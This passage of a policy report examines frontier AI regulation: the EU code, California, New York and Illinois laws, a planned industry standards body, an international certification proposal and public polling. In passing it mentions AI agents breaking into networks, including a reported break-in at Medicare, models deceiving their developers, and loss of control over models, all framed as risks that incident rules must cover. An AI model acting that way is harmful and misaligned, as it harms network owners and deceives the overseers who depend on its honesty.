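*Bias Baked In*, which Corporate Europe Observatory published in January 2025, identified 143 members of the committee and found that 55% represented companies or consultancies and 9% represented civil society groups. Microsoft and IBM had four people each, Google at least three and Amazon two.

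Counting seats overstates the companies' control in that national standards bodies cast the formal votes and the Commission can refuse to recognise a finished standard. But it also understates their control, because standards work is slow and unpaid, and whoever can afford to send the same engineer to meetings for three years will write much of the text before the vote. The committee also deals mainly with AI in risky uses such as hiring and medical devices, so this evidence is only indirectly relevant to frontier models.

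### When does a change amount to capture?

Susan Webb Yackee and Jason Webb Yackee examined more than 30 American federal rules and almost 1,700 public comments for *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006). They found that agencies tended to change final rules to suit business commenters, but not to suit other commenters. This is good evidence of unequal influence in general, but it does not show whether the businesses were right about the particular changes.

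Suppose a draft rule gives a company two days to report that one of its AI agents has broken into somebody's network, and developers persuade the drafters to allow ten by saying that searching the records takes that long. If the search does take ten days, the drafters have learned something and the new rule is better. If it takes one, the companies have only gained eight more days before they must report the break-in. Comparing the two drafts wouldn't show which is true, but an outside tester who has searched such records could tell the drafters.

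The European Code's move on discrimination may have an innocent explanation. The AI Act defines a systemic risk as one specific to the high-impact capabilities of the most advanced models, but even an ordinary model can discriminate against job applicants. The chairs may therefore have concluded that discrimination belonged elsewhere in the Act. Companies wanted the same result, so the timing doesn't show whether the chairs were following the definition or responding to the companies.

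The link between company comments and changes to the rules is much clearer in California. In July 2024 Anthropic asked legislators to amend SB 1047, a bill to make developers of large models guard against catastrophes. It wanted the state to punish companies mainly for actual harm instead of enforcing detailed precautions beforehand, and it opposed a new state agency for frontier models. The August amendments dropped the agency and sharply limited the attorney general's power to sue before any harm. The bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, credited Anthropic with some of the changes. The company then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but the governor vetoed it.

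Anthropic clearly influenced the bill's text. Its argument was reasonable, since nobody in 2024 could say with confidence which precautions worked. But lawsuits after a disaster are a weak remedy if the damage exceeds what the company can pay, and a regulator with no staff of its own would have stayed dependent on developers. Under Carpenter and Moss's definition, showing regulatory capture would also require evidence that Anthropic intended to move the bill away from the public interest, and there is none.

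If drafters published each substantial request, who made it, and why they accepted or refused it, anyone could check whether they were more likely to accept the same reason when it came from a company than from someone else.

### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed that the industry pay for a body to test frontier models before release. He modelled it on FINRA, the stockbrokers' self-regulator, which the SEC supervises. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, he wrote that AI with all the cognitive abilities of a person was "probably only a few short years away". According to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), he wanted the body to be working by the end of the year and able to coordinate an industry-wide slowdown if dangers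 grew.

The idea attracted people who agree on little else. In *A FINRA for AI?*, Kahn (2026) lists Microsoft's Satya Nadella among its supporters and says that even David Sacks preferred it to direct government regulation. Bloomberg reported that the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had helped develop a version that the SEC would oversee.

Google, Anthropic and OpenAI had asked for public oversight of their new body, but that version stalled. A draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration, according to Stan (2026) in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. One reason was open opposition from Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang, according to 李 in *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, which summarizes reporting by The Information for a Chinese financial news site. The White House then told the three developers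 to agree on standards among themselves before the government did any more.

etnet's *Anthropic、OpenAI及Google擬合作成立AI產業安全標準機構* (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had been meeting since July about creating a body to set AI safety standards. OpenAI's Sam Altman said that the leading labs would have to create such a body even without the American government's support. On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies planned to go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. They tentatively called it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, or SAFA.

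The authority would support outside tests of models before release, write rules for reporting safety incidents, specify how companies should keep their existing promises, and certify auditors. Its founders had not decided whether it should also run tests itself. Some thought CAISI had too few resources for the job. CAISI's director had also resigned in July after about three months, and the administration had replaced its first choice for the post because he had once worked for Anthropic.

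The authority had apparently not opened by early December 2026, although some coverage makes it sound like a working institution. In late September the working group was still discussing who might lead the authority and had not approached some of the people on its list. The three companies have published no charter, membership list or rulebook since. The external auditors promised under the White House accord are a separate arrangement, so appointing them would not mean that the authority had begun work.

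### What the design leaves open

The plan reported in September differs from what Hassabis proposed in July.

| | Hassabis's proposal, July | The companies' plan, September |
|---|---|---|
| Public oversight | Answerable to the US government | None planned |
| Board | Independent majority, with seats for industry, government and open-source developers | Candidates for leadership under discussion; no voting rules published |
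| Funding | Mostly from industry | No details published |
| Models covered | Every frontier model, including foreign and open ones | Meta and many open-source developers outside the first round |
| Tests before release | Voluntary at first, up to 30 days before release; compulsory later | Support for outside tests; the authority's own role undecided |
| Power over release | Models that fail could not enter the US market once tests become compulsory | Not set out |

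How much power an independent majority has depends on the voting rules. On a board of 15 with eight independent members, those eight could tighten a standard by simple majority. If changes needed two-thirds, or ten votes, the other seven members could block any change. It also matters who picks the independent members. According to 李, candidates under discussion for scientific adviser include Beth Barnes, who runs METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation and advises CAISI. Both are highly qualified, but METR might need a certificate from the authority to audit the authority's founders, and Christiano would have a formal tie to one of the companies under review.

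Hassabis argued that the industry must pay because large-scale tests need scarce talent and a great deal of computing, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). A familiar objection is that FINRA, too, favours the firms that fund it, and Kahn cites a former FINRA enforcement chief who thought its fines were too low. The AI authority would be in a weaker position than FINRA because its members, unlike brokers, could stop paying after an unwelcome ruling. If three companies each supplied a third of a voluntary authority's budget, it could lose a third of its staff when one left. Fixing contributions several years ahead, and requiring departing members to keep paying them, would help.

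A voluntary body's strongest penalty is usually expulsion, which would hurt an AI company only if customers, insurers or governments cared about membership. At the start, they would have little reason to. No published account includes a right of appeal for companies or outsiders, or a power for a public authority to overturn decisions. Under Hassabis's original plan, the government could have provided both.

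Rivals worry instead that members will use a safety standard against products they do not make, as has happened in another industry. In 1980, makers of steel pipes for electrical wiring feared that an influential American fire-safety code would approve plastic ones. They recruited 230 people to join the private association that wrote the code and vote at its annual meeting, where the proposal to approve plastic pipes failed by 394 votes to 390. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), the Supreme Court held that the steel companies had no immunity from antitrust law, partly because the association was private and its members had economic reasons to restrain competition.

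The authority would write the benchmarks that determine which models need testing, and its founders sell closed models. A benchmark that required testing for a downloadable model but not for a slightly weaker paid one might reflect a real difference in danger, since nobody can recall published weights, but it would also benefit the founders. Letting developers of open models vote on the benchmarks, or appeal to someone outside the authority, would make it easier to tell whether the difference in treatment was justified.

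Bengio accepted the practical case for starting with voluntary tests but asked for "a clear and precise roadmap" to compulsory ones. American electricity companies made that transition without a roadmap. In 1968 they founded a council to write voluntary standards for keeping the grid running. In August 2003 a blackout cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada, and investigators found that grid operators had violated the council's standards. Congress made the standards enforceable in 2005. The industry's organisation still writes them, but a federal commission must approve them and can send them back.

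That precedent suggests the authority could be useful, because Congress could build on standards that engineers had already tried. The timing is much less encouraging, since voluntary compliance lasted for 37 years and ended after a disaster. That disaster left people without power for a day or two, and an epidemic would have done far more harm.

### Who else might hold the pen

OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules on 9 September 2026, Reuters reported. It is also helping to create Appia, a voluntary body that will turn international standards into criteria that outside assessors can apply. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* describes the project. Supporting both is consistent if Appia is a stopgap, but its members may come to prefer it to mandatory rules, since a working industry scheme gives legislators a reason to wait.

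According to the White House accord, its measures may later make sense as law. AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*, a hostile commentary on the accord, argues that the six companies would then have written rules they already meet, leaving smaller rivals to pay to catch up. It also reports that Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, regards the companies' safety campaign as a way to lock out competitors. The worry about cost is fair, but a rule that only required what large developers already do would not be evidence of their motives, because a sensible legislator might choose the same starting point, knowing it to be feasible.

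*A Blueprint for Federal AI Governance*, from the American advocacy group ARI, proposes that a regulator write the standards, drawing on industry practice, the government's own technical analysis and independent research. Standards could never fall below a level already set. Companies could still influence the standards by supplying evidence, but they could not revise them to be weaker, as several have done with their own frameworks. The drawback is that a mistaken requirement would be as hard to remove as a good one.

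#### Trager's proposal for certifying countries

Robert Trager (2026), an Oxford researcher on AI governance, proposed an international standards body of member countries in Foreign Affairs on 3 December. Governments would agree on safety standards and write them into national law. The body would certify the countries that had done so, but would not send inspectors into companies. Members would share AI technology only with countries that met the standards. The rules might forbid releasing models that pose serious biological risks and require companies to accept monitoring and outside evaluation.

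Trager's model for an AI body is the Financial Action Task Force, which seven governments created in 1989 with a short paragraph in a summit declaration. The task force assesses whether countries' laws and regulators stop money laundering, and puts countries that fail on a black or grey list. Banks then avoid business in those countries or charge more for it. The task force has grown from 16 members to 40, and about 200 jurisdictions have committed to its standards. He thinks an AI body could start within months, and notes that the task force adopted rules on terrorist financing within weeks of the attacks of September 2001.

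This design answers the main objection to the companies' authority, because governments would have the votes and every national standard would have a public enforcer. It would also reach foreign developers that don't want to join an American group. But companies could still influence the standards through their own governments, and American officials would presumably bring positions that American companies had helped write.

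A country's laws are public, which Trager says would make compliance easy to check, but they don't show whether anyone enforces them. The task force learned this from experience, and since 2013 it has assessed how well countries' systems work as well as what their laws require. An AI body would need to do the same, so it would need some information about what happened inside companies. Trager suggests using data from the firms that supply computing power, which could reveal a large training run but not a careless safety test.

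The standards would be hardest to enforce against the countries that matter most. A bank can stop dealing with a small offshore centre at little cost, but if the United States failed the standards, other members would have to give up the best models or ignore their own rule. Trager expects the United States and China to join if enough of their trading partners do. The current American government sounds unpersuaded. In October its national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, said that cybersecurity "cannot be turned over to the international institutions", according to The Straits Times' *Minimum safety standards, independent testing are a must to build trust*.

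#### Businesses outside the group

Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the leading American labs in September of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He said he accepted the need for guardrails and that "the dispute is over who writes them". Cohere has an interest in lighter rules, and Stelling and colleagues gave its safety framework their lowest score. But according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, Cohere has since joined Anthropic, OpenAI and others in the Paris call for AI safety and security, which commits them to allow some independent testing. That makes it hard to dismiss his complaint as opposition to all rules.

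Businesses that buy AI also want a say, and their interests differ from the developers'. A hospital or an airline would like developers to disclose more and to pay when a model fails, but it also wants the newest model soon and at a low price. In July 2025, more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, Lufthansa and Mercedes-Benz, signed a letter asking the EU to delay parts of the AI Act for two years. Mistral, a developer, also signed the letter and later signed the Code. Giving buyers seats on a standards body would dilute the developers' control, but buyers can't be expected to represent people who neither make nor buy AI.

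## How laws and agreements divide the work between companies, auditors and regulators

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier AI since 2025, and the European Union's rules became enforceable in August 2026. The White House and the French government have also obtained voluntary promises from AI companies. These arrangements differ in who writes the standard, tests, judges and punishes, and the company under scrutiny often does more than one of these jobs.

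| Law or agreement | Who writes the standard | Who tests or audits | Who judges | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Company | Company and any outsiders it admits | A court, if the attorney general sues | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Company | Company and any outsiders it admits | A court, if the attorney general sues | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
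| Illinois SB 315, audits from 2028 | Company | Company, plus a yearly auditor it hires | The auditor gives an opinion; a court decides if the attorney general sues | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| California SB 813, from January 2027 | A verification organisation proposes its own methods | The same organisation, if a company hires it | The same organisation, without legal force | None |
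| EU AI Act | EU legislature, in general terms; a code adds detail | Company, outside testers and the Commission | Commission, subject to the EU's courts | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| White House accord | Company | Internal team and external auditor | Company's board | None |
| Paris commitments | The signatories, in general terms | Independent evaluators | Nobody named | None |

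The American state laws share much of their wording. California and Illinois both define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and both place the heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Both set the threshold for a catastrophe at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured or more than $1 billion in damage, the same figures that Anthropic's draft federal bill later used. Neither the two laws nor the bill gives a number for how likely the harm has to be, so each company decides that for itself.

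### Holding a company to its own framework

Under *California SB 53* (2025), as reproduced in AGORA's database of AI laws, a large developer must publish and follow a framework describing how it approaches ten subjects. These include its thresholds for dangerous capabilities, its safeguards, the security of its unreleased model weights and the risks of using its models internally. The Act doesn't set any of these capability thresholds. The framework must also describe how the company uses third parties to assess risk, but the Act doesn't expressly require the company to use any.

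When a large developer releases a new model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and say how far outsiders took part in them. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, it must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from using its models internally. These reports give officials some information about models that nobody outside the company can buy or test.

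The attorney general can seek a penalty if a company fails to publish a required document, misleads people about its risks, doesn't report a serious incident or breaks its own framework. The last provision makes a company's voluntary promises legally binding, but the company can still rewrite them. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. Nobody has to approve the change, and on the Act's wording it could take effect before the public sees it. A company that dropped a threshold two weeks after nearly reaching it, as Anthropic did in February 2026, would only have to publish the change and explain why.

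That is still better than a purely voluntary framework. A company can't excuse an earlier violation by changing the rule afterwards, and a false explanation could also be a violation unless the company gave it in good faith and on reasonable grounds.

SB 53 requires companies to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But the theft of a model's weights, or a loss of control over a model, counts only if somebody is hurt or killed. Companies must also report harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about, and cases where a model deceives its developer in a way that materially increases such a risk. The Medicare break-in hurt nobody, so a similar one at a Californian agency would probably not be reportable unless the agent had also deceived OpenAI.

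The Act also protects employees who work on these risks if they report a serious danger to the attorney general, a federal authority, or a manager or colleague with power to investigate. It does not list outside evaluators, so a safety researcher who took the same concern to METR would have to look to other laws for protection. This matters because OpenAI has dismissed three researchers over their contacts with outsiders.

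#### New York's version

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* closely follows the design of California's SB 53. It repeats one of that law's opening findings almost word for word, that collective safety depends partly on developers "taking due care". The governor signed an amended version in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Companies will have 72 hours to report an incident, much less time than in California. But the Act has no whistleblower protections, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

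New York and Illinois each have a filing requirement that resembles licensing but is closer to registering a business than to approving a medicine. According to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*, no large developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York unless it has a current disclosure statement on file and has paid its share of costs. Illinois has a similar clause, with a penalty of $1,000 a day for not filing. The Illinois statement covers the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, but not what its models can do.

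These laws give victims little help. Illinois and New York expressly rule out private lawsuits for violations, according to Wilson Sonsini, another law firm. In California, only the attorney general can seek civil penalties, though employees can sue over retaliation. Nobody else can seek the penalties if an attorney general is too busy or is reluctant to sue one of the state's largest employers.

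### Auditors who check compliance

Illinois is the only one of the three states to require outside audits. Under its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year, starting in January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later. The Daily Herald reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill.

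The audit works as follows:

1. The company chooses an auditor with demonstrated competence. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay may not depend on the result.
2. The auditor gets access to everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of what the company has published. The company may insist that the auditor read sensitive material on its premises and take no notes.
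3. The auditor reports whether the company has "substantially complied", describes any material deviations and assesses the company's internal controls.
4. Within 30 days the company publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the report, and sends the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency agency.

This gives the auditor better terms than some evaluators have negotiated. A company can't keep an unfavourable report secret, whereas OpenAI had to approve METR's June post before METR could publish it. But the company makes the redactions, and even the attorney general is entitled only to the redacted version. The company must justify each redaction and keep the full report for as long as the model is in use, plus five years. An attorney general who suspected that the company had hidden something damaging would probably need to demand the full text in a lawsuit.

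The auditor judges the company against the Act's requirements, the most important of which is that the company follow its own framework. The company can change the framework between audits. If a company set a reckless threshold and kept to it, the auditor would have to report that it had complied. The recommendations the Act asks for also concern how to ensure compliance, not whether the company has promised enough. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to judge companies against industry best practice as well, and to define their own measures instead of accepting the company's.

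The Illinois law's payment rules improve on Gujarat's old system by barring companies from offering a bonus for a clean report, but they keep its main weakness, because a company can still hire a different auditor the next year. Brundage and colleagues propose standard contract terms to stop companies shopping for lenient auditors, and waiting periods for people who move between companies and audit firms. The Illinois law includes neither measure. It also doesn't define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether Accenture, which has a joint business group with Anthropic, could audit Anthropic.

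Opponents criticized the bill's use of third-party auditors. John Curran, the Republican leader in the state senate, said he saw nothing to stop "my next-door neighbor from being a third-party auditor", according to CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances*. Legislators then added requirements for who can be an auditor, but a representative of the industry group TechNet still objected that private firms would be making "highly subjective determinations".

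TechNet has a point, since companies fill their frameworks with phrases such as "as appropriate". But the auditor's opinion has little legal force. A company can be fined for not having an audit, but an unfavorable audit isn't itself a violation. The attorney general would have to persuade a court that the company had broken its framework or some other part of the Act, and the company could argue that the auditor had misread the framework.

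#### California's voluntary verifiers

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills on AI auditing on 9 September 2026. CIO Dive reports that AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors, with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. SB 813 has the state recognise independent verification organisations, which are auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks.

The law, *SB 813* (GovBuddy, 2026), gives a state agency until January 2028 to decide how auditors can qualify. Each applicant must propose the benchmarks, metrics and methods it will use. Unlike in the Illinois system, a developer can't change a verification organisation's methods by amending its own framework. Companies contribute expertise through working groups, which must include engineers from competing AI companies as well as AI safety experts. The agency must also set up a procedure for removing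 an organisation's recognition for conflicts of interest, poor security or conduct that casts doubt on its competence.

No developer has to hire a verification organisation. Sen. Jerry McNerney's office calls the law a "voluntary flexible framework" in *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. The main legal reason to take part is that if someone sues a developer over harm from its AI, the court may consider the audit, although this doesn't decide the case. A careful developer might find that worth paying for. A developer that expects criticism has good reason to avoid an audit, because lawyers for people harmed by its AI could ask for the resulting document. Any developer can also look for the verification organisation whose methods suit it best.

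Legislators removed the stronger parts of the bill. An earlier version, described in a California State Assembly analysis, would have created an AI Standards and Safety Commission and allowed audits against an "advanced safety standard". The final law defines a covered audit only as a check on the controls a company needs to comply with state law. If that state law is SB 53, the auditor checks only whether the company followed a framework it wrote itself.

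### General duties and a code

The European Union's AI Act sets the legal standard itself instead of adopting the company's framework. Article 55 gives four duties to the provider of any general-purpose model with "systemic risk", meaning a risk specific to the most capable models. The provider must test the model, including by attacking its safeguards; assess and reduce systemic risks; track and report serious incidents without undue delay; and keep the model secure. The legislature wrote these duties broadly enough to cover models that did not yet exist.

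A company can use the Code of Practice to show that it meets its four duties under the EU AI Act. The Code requires each signatory to write a framework, define levels of risk, say in advance which levels are acceptable, and go ahead with a model only if its risks are acceptable. It also sets deadlines for first reports of incidents, from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other kinds of harm. Meta refused to sign the Code, so it must show the Commission another adequate way of meeting the same duties.

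In the EU, as in California, the company writes the first version of its own threshold. If somebody objects, a Californian company that has followed its framework has a strong defence, because the law requires it to follow that framework. Article 55 requires a European provider to reduce the risk adequately, however it revises its framework, so a provider that has followed its framework may still have fallen short. The Commission decides whether it has.

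The EU has no equivalent of the Illinois auditor, who checks every year whether a company has complied. Under the Code, outside testers examine models, and their results go to the company and the Commission. The Commission can also appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf and demand access to the model for them.

Fines are also much larger in Europe than in Illinois. A developer with annual sales of $20 billion could owe up to $600 million in Europe, but at most $1 million for a first violation in Illinois, which is less than half an hour of its sales. The Illinois fine would hardly affect a company's decision about whether to delay a profitable release, so the state's law relies mostly on embarrassment, lawyers' caution and the fear of losing customers.

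The drawback of the European approach is that nobody can be sure beforehand what "adequate" means. Companies may hold back useful models to be safe, or guess the meaning wrongly. The Commission also needs enough expertise to disagree with a developer and be right. By late November 2026 it was still questioning OpenAI and Anthropic, so neither its judgement nor its willingness to impose a large fine has really been tested.

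### When the company and the auditor disagree

In the earlier hypothetical, a company's model attacks 20 practice networks. The company's framework restricts a model with 10 or more break-ins to vetted customers, but doesn't define "break-in". In March 2028 the company counts nine and releases the model to everyone. An auditor later reads the logs and finds four more attempts in which the model took control of a computer but failed to copy the file it was supposed to steal. The auditor counts these as break-ins, which brings the total to 13.

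In Illinois the auditor might not find this until the yearly audit, months after the release. The auditor would record a material deviation along with the company's explanation. The company would publish the report within 30 days, probably without the details of the four attacks, since it is allowed to remove anything that would endanger cybersecurity. The model would stay on sale, because the Act has no procedure for settling the disagreement and gives nobody the power to withdraw the model.

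The attorney general could then sue the company for breaking its framework. The court would have to decide what the company had meant by "break-in" rather than how dangerous the model was, so the company might win even if the model were helping criminals every day. If it lost, it would pay up to $1 million. Meanwhile, it could amend its framework to count only a stolen file as a break-in, and next year's auditor would have to apply that definition.

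In Europe, suppose the company has signed the Code and an outside tester raises the same objection before release. The company would have to send the Commission's AI Office a report on the model, including any available report from the tester. It could still decide that nine was the right count and release the model, because it doesn't need permission.

The Commission could ask for the logs. If it was still unsure, it could rerun the test or appoint experts to do so. It might find that the model now got into 14 networks. It could then ask the company to add safeguards or, if necessary, restrict access, and the company could challenge that in court. Redefining "break-in" would not help the company much, because the question would be whether it had dealt with the risk.

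The disagreement might also be about the threshold. Suppose the auditor accepts the count of nine but thinks any model with more than five break-ins is too dangerous for the public. The Act gives an Illinois auditor no basis for reporting that as a failure. The European Commission can consider that objection, but it would need evidence that nine break-ins on practice networks meant a serious danger to real ones, and the company's lawyer would find many experts to dispute that.

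The auditor may be wrong. Perhaps those four computers held nothing useful and no competent tester would count them. Brundage and colleagues want companies to have a structured chance to correct factual errors before an audit is final, but no influence over its conclusions. The Illinois report must explain the rationale for a deviation, but the Act does not let the company appeal to a more expert body. A small technical panel that could rerun a disputed test within, say, two weeks would help both an unfairly criticised company and members of the public who want to know whether the model is safe.

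Neither regime stops the model from being sold to everyone during the dispute. In Europe, the Commission could at least end sales later, but it has no deadline to decide.

### Promises without a statute

The White House accord's four commitments cover internal controls, an internal team to check them, an external auditor and an independent board committee. Each company writes its own controls and can presumably change them. The companies are due to hire their auditors a month before they need minimum internal standards, so an auditor who starts promptly may have no settled standards to audit against.

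Supporters value the accord for avoiding legislation. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, welcomes the White House's voluntary approach as "in many ways a positive step" towards a standard for self-regulation, but says in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (2026) that it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. Companies can set up internal controls and board committees cheaply and far faster than Congress can pass a law. A future regulator could also inspect them.

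The accord creates no penalties, but the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could arguably punish a company for breaking it. American law forbids deceptive business practices, and the FTC has long treated a company's public promises as claims that can deceive customers. In 2011 it accused Facebook of breaking its privacy promises. Facebook settled without paying a fine but accepted a binding order, and in 2019 it paid $5 billion for violating that order.

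As that history suggests, a company often faces little penalty for its first broken promise. The FTC would also have to show that the promise was specific enough to break and that it mattered to customers. "We will have an external auditor" is specific enough, but "we will have internal controls" barely is. Because the agency now answers to the president who signed the accord, I don't expect much from this route while he is in office.

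State law may offer a better remedy than FTC enforcement. California's SB 53 forbids materially false statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk. If a company falsely announced that its external auditor had approved its safeguards, the state's attorney general could sue regardless of the FTC's position. Lying about safeguards would therefore be risky, though the accord would still not require the company to have good ones.

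The Paris commitments of 9 November involve several governments and seven companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, according to Libnanews (2026). The developers agree to share information about known risks and to plan how to interrupt their models. Evaluations should cover malicious use and loss of control, and non-sensitive results would go into a public directory.

That directory could be the most useful part. If it listed every evaluation, including those with secret results, readers could see when a company had skipped a test that its rivals had run. But the French government's announcement included no timetable or sanctions. Japan's prime minister stressed that countries might take different approaches to monitoring models, which makes a single standard unlikely soon.

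### Proposals for federal and Australian law

Several proposals would make outside scrutiny compulsory. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill, would require frontier developers to embed outside evaluators in their development work. OpenAI backs the bill, according to *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026). A legal right of access would be much stronger than the agreements OpenAI has signed so far, under which the company largely decides what each evaluator examines.

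Access determines who can test an AI system, but not what happens after the test. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Rubio-Licht that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". She wants agreed ways of measuring risk, channels for telling the right people about a failed test, and a duty to fix the problem. Without these, evaluators under the FRONTIER Act could have no more power over a company than METR has today.

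Senator Maria Cantwell's framework, published on 7 October, would have a federal agency, not the companies, write the standard. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would develop standards for systems that could cause catastrophic harm, MeriTalk reports. Government and independent experts would test models continuously, and auditors would verify before release that a developer met the federal safeguards. Developers would have to give testers the access they needed and report failures of critical safeguards, including loss of control over an agent.

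Under this plan, an auditor would judge a company against NIST's standard, which the company could lobby NIST to change but couldn't amend itself. That would fix the biggest weakness of the Illinois audit. NIST would still depend on the developers for much of its information. It is also part of the Commerce Department, which issued the unexplained order against Anthropic's models in June, so a law based on Cantwell's outline would need to protect the standard from political interference. The law would also need to specify who rules on a disputed audit and whether the company may release the model in the meantime.

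Australia's plan of 10 November puts a new regulator in charge of enforcement and leaves the technical work to the country's AI Safety Institute. Piper Alderman lists six proposed duties. Companies would have to:

- keep their models secure throughout development and use;
- identify and manage serious risks;
- allow independent evaluation;
- report incidents rapidly;
- publish safety and security frameworks;
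- respond to updated standards and rules as the technology changes.

The last duty suggests that public standards could override a company's own framework, but the government has not said who would write them. It has also not decided what an evaluator could see, how large the penalties would be, or whether they would apply to directors personally. All six duties match recommendations that a parliamentary committee sent the prime minister in October. Australia is a small market, so a developer that found the rules too strict could threaten to leave. A duty that resembled European or American law would be easier to enforce, because companies would already be doing most of what it required.

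#### Elections and federal override

Congress could cancel the state laws by passing a federal one. Under its own terms, SB 53 doesn't apply where federal law overrides it. But in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. President Trump has since tried to block state AI laws without Congress. An executive order can't repeal a state law, but in December 2025 he ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge these laws in court, and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states whose laws he considered too burdensome.

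The Senate did not advance a comprehensive AI package before its recess for the November 2026 elections, according to MeriTalk. The elections left the state laws in place but changed who will write the next federal bill. Cantwell is the senior Democrat on the Senate committee that handles much of this legislation and could chair it from January, when her party takes control. A bill that abolished state rules without replacing them now looks less likely to pass, and Trump could still veto one that replaced them with strong federal standards.

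A federal standard could also take the place of state rules without Congress formally overriding them. California and Illinois both let a company meet some or all of its state duties by following a federal law or guidance document that the state has recognised as a substitute. California requires that the document be intended to address catastrophic risk and that the federal rules on reporting incidents be at least as strict as its own. Illinois also requires independent audits at least equivalent to its own. A federal standard without audits might therefore satisfy California but could not replace the Illinois law unless Congress overrode it. Congress has about a year to decide before the first Illinois audits are due.

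## What the public, experts and company staff say they want

There is a good deal of polling on AI regulation, nearly all of it American. Most of it asks whether people want more regulation, and most people do. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact*, 65% of adults surveyed in February and March 2026 said the government had done "too little" to regulate AI. Only a few pollsters have asked who should write the rules, who should test models, and who should prevail when a company and the government disagree.

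### Who should write the rules, run the tests and settle disputes

The polling firm Verasight asked the most direct question about final authority in its *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026), which polled 1,690 American adults on 18 and 19 June, within a week of the Commerce Department's order against Anthropic's models. Respondents could say that in safety disputes the government "should generally have the final say, even if AI companies disagree", that the companies should have it "since they understand the technology better than regulators", or that they weren't sure. The wording probably helped the companies, because it gave a reason to trust them and none to trust the government. Even so, respondents chose the government over the companies by more than three to one. According to Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026), 53% of Democrats and 52% of Republicans chose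 the government.

A 2025 survey by Gallup and a think tank, the Special Competitive Studies Project, asked separately about writing rules for AI and testing AI models. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* (Vigers and Lall) reports the results. The shares add up to more than 100%, so respondents could evidently choose several answers.

The AI Policy Institute (AIPI), an advocacy group that favours regulation, polled 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June 2026 and made them choose between options. Its *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) gives the results.

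| Poll | Question | Government | Companies | Other answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verasight, June 2026 | Who should have the final say in safety disputes? | 49% | 15% | 35% not sure |
| AIPI, June 2026 | Who should lead on safety standards? | 62% | 24% | 14% neither or unsure |
| Gallup, from Vigers and Lall, 2025 | Who should write the rules? | 54% | 53% for companies together; 16% for each company alone | |
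| Gallup, from Vigers and Lall, 2025 | Who should run safety tests before release? | 48% | 37% | 72% independent experts |

In the Gallup survey, rules that companies write together were about as popular as government rules. Americans apparently don't much object to an industry standards body like the one Google, Anthropic and OpenAI are planning, but they object to each company writing its own rules, which is how frontier safety frameworks work. However, respondents who chose both the government and the companies as rule-writers may want them to share the job, or may not have considered what should happen when they disagree.

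Far more respondents wanted independent experts to handle testing than wanted the government or the companies to do it. The survey did not cover who should choose or pay these experts, although who chose and paid auditors in Gujarat greatly affected their honesty.

AIPI's respondents also preferred mandatory government review of the most capable models to voluntary review, by 65% to 22%. Republicans seem to agree, although their president favours voluntary arrangements. In a May 2026 poll of Republican voters for the advocacy group ARI, 71% wanted mandatory testing, 17% voluntary testing by companies and 12% no testing before release, according to The Hill's *Majority of Republicans support mandatory AI testing* (2026).

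### Low trust in companies and in government

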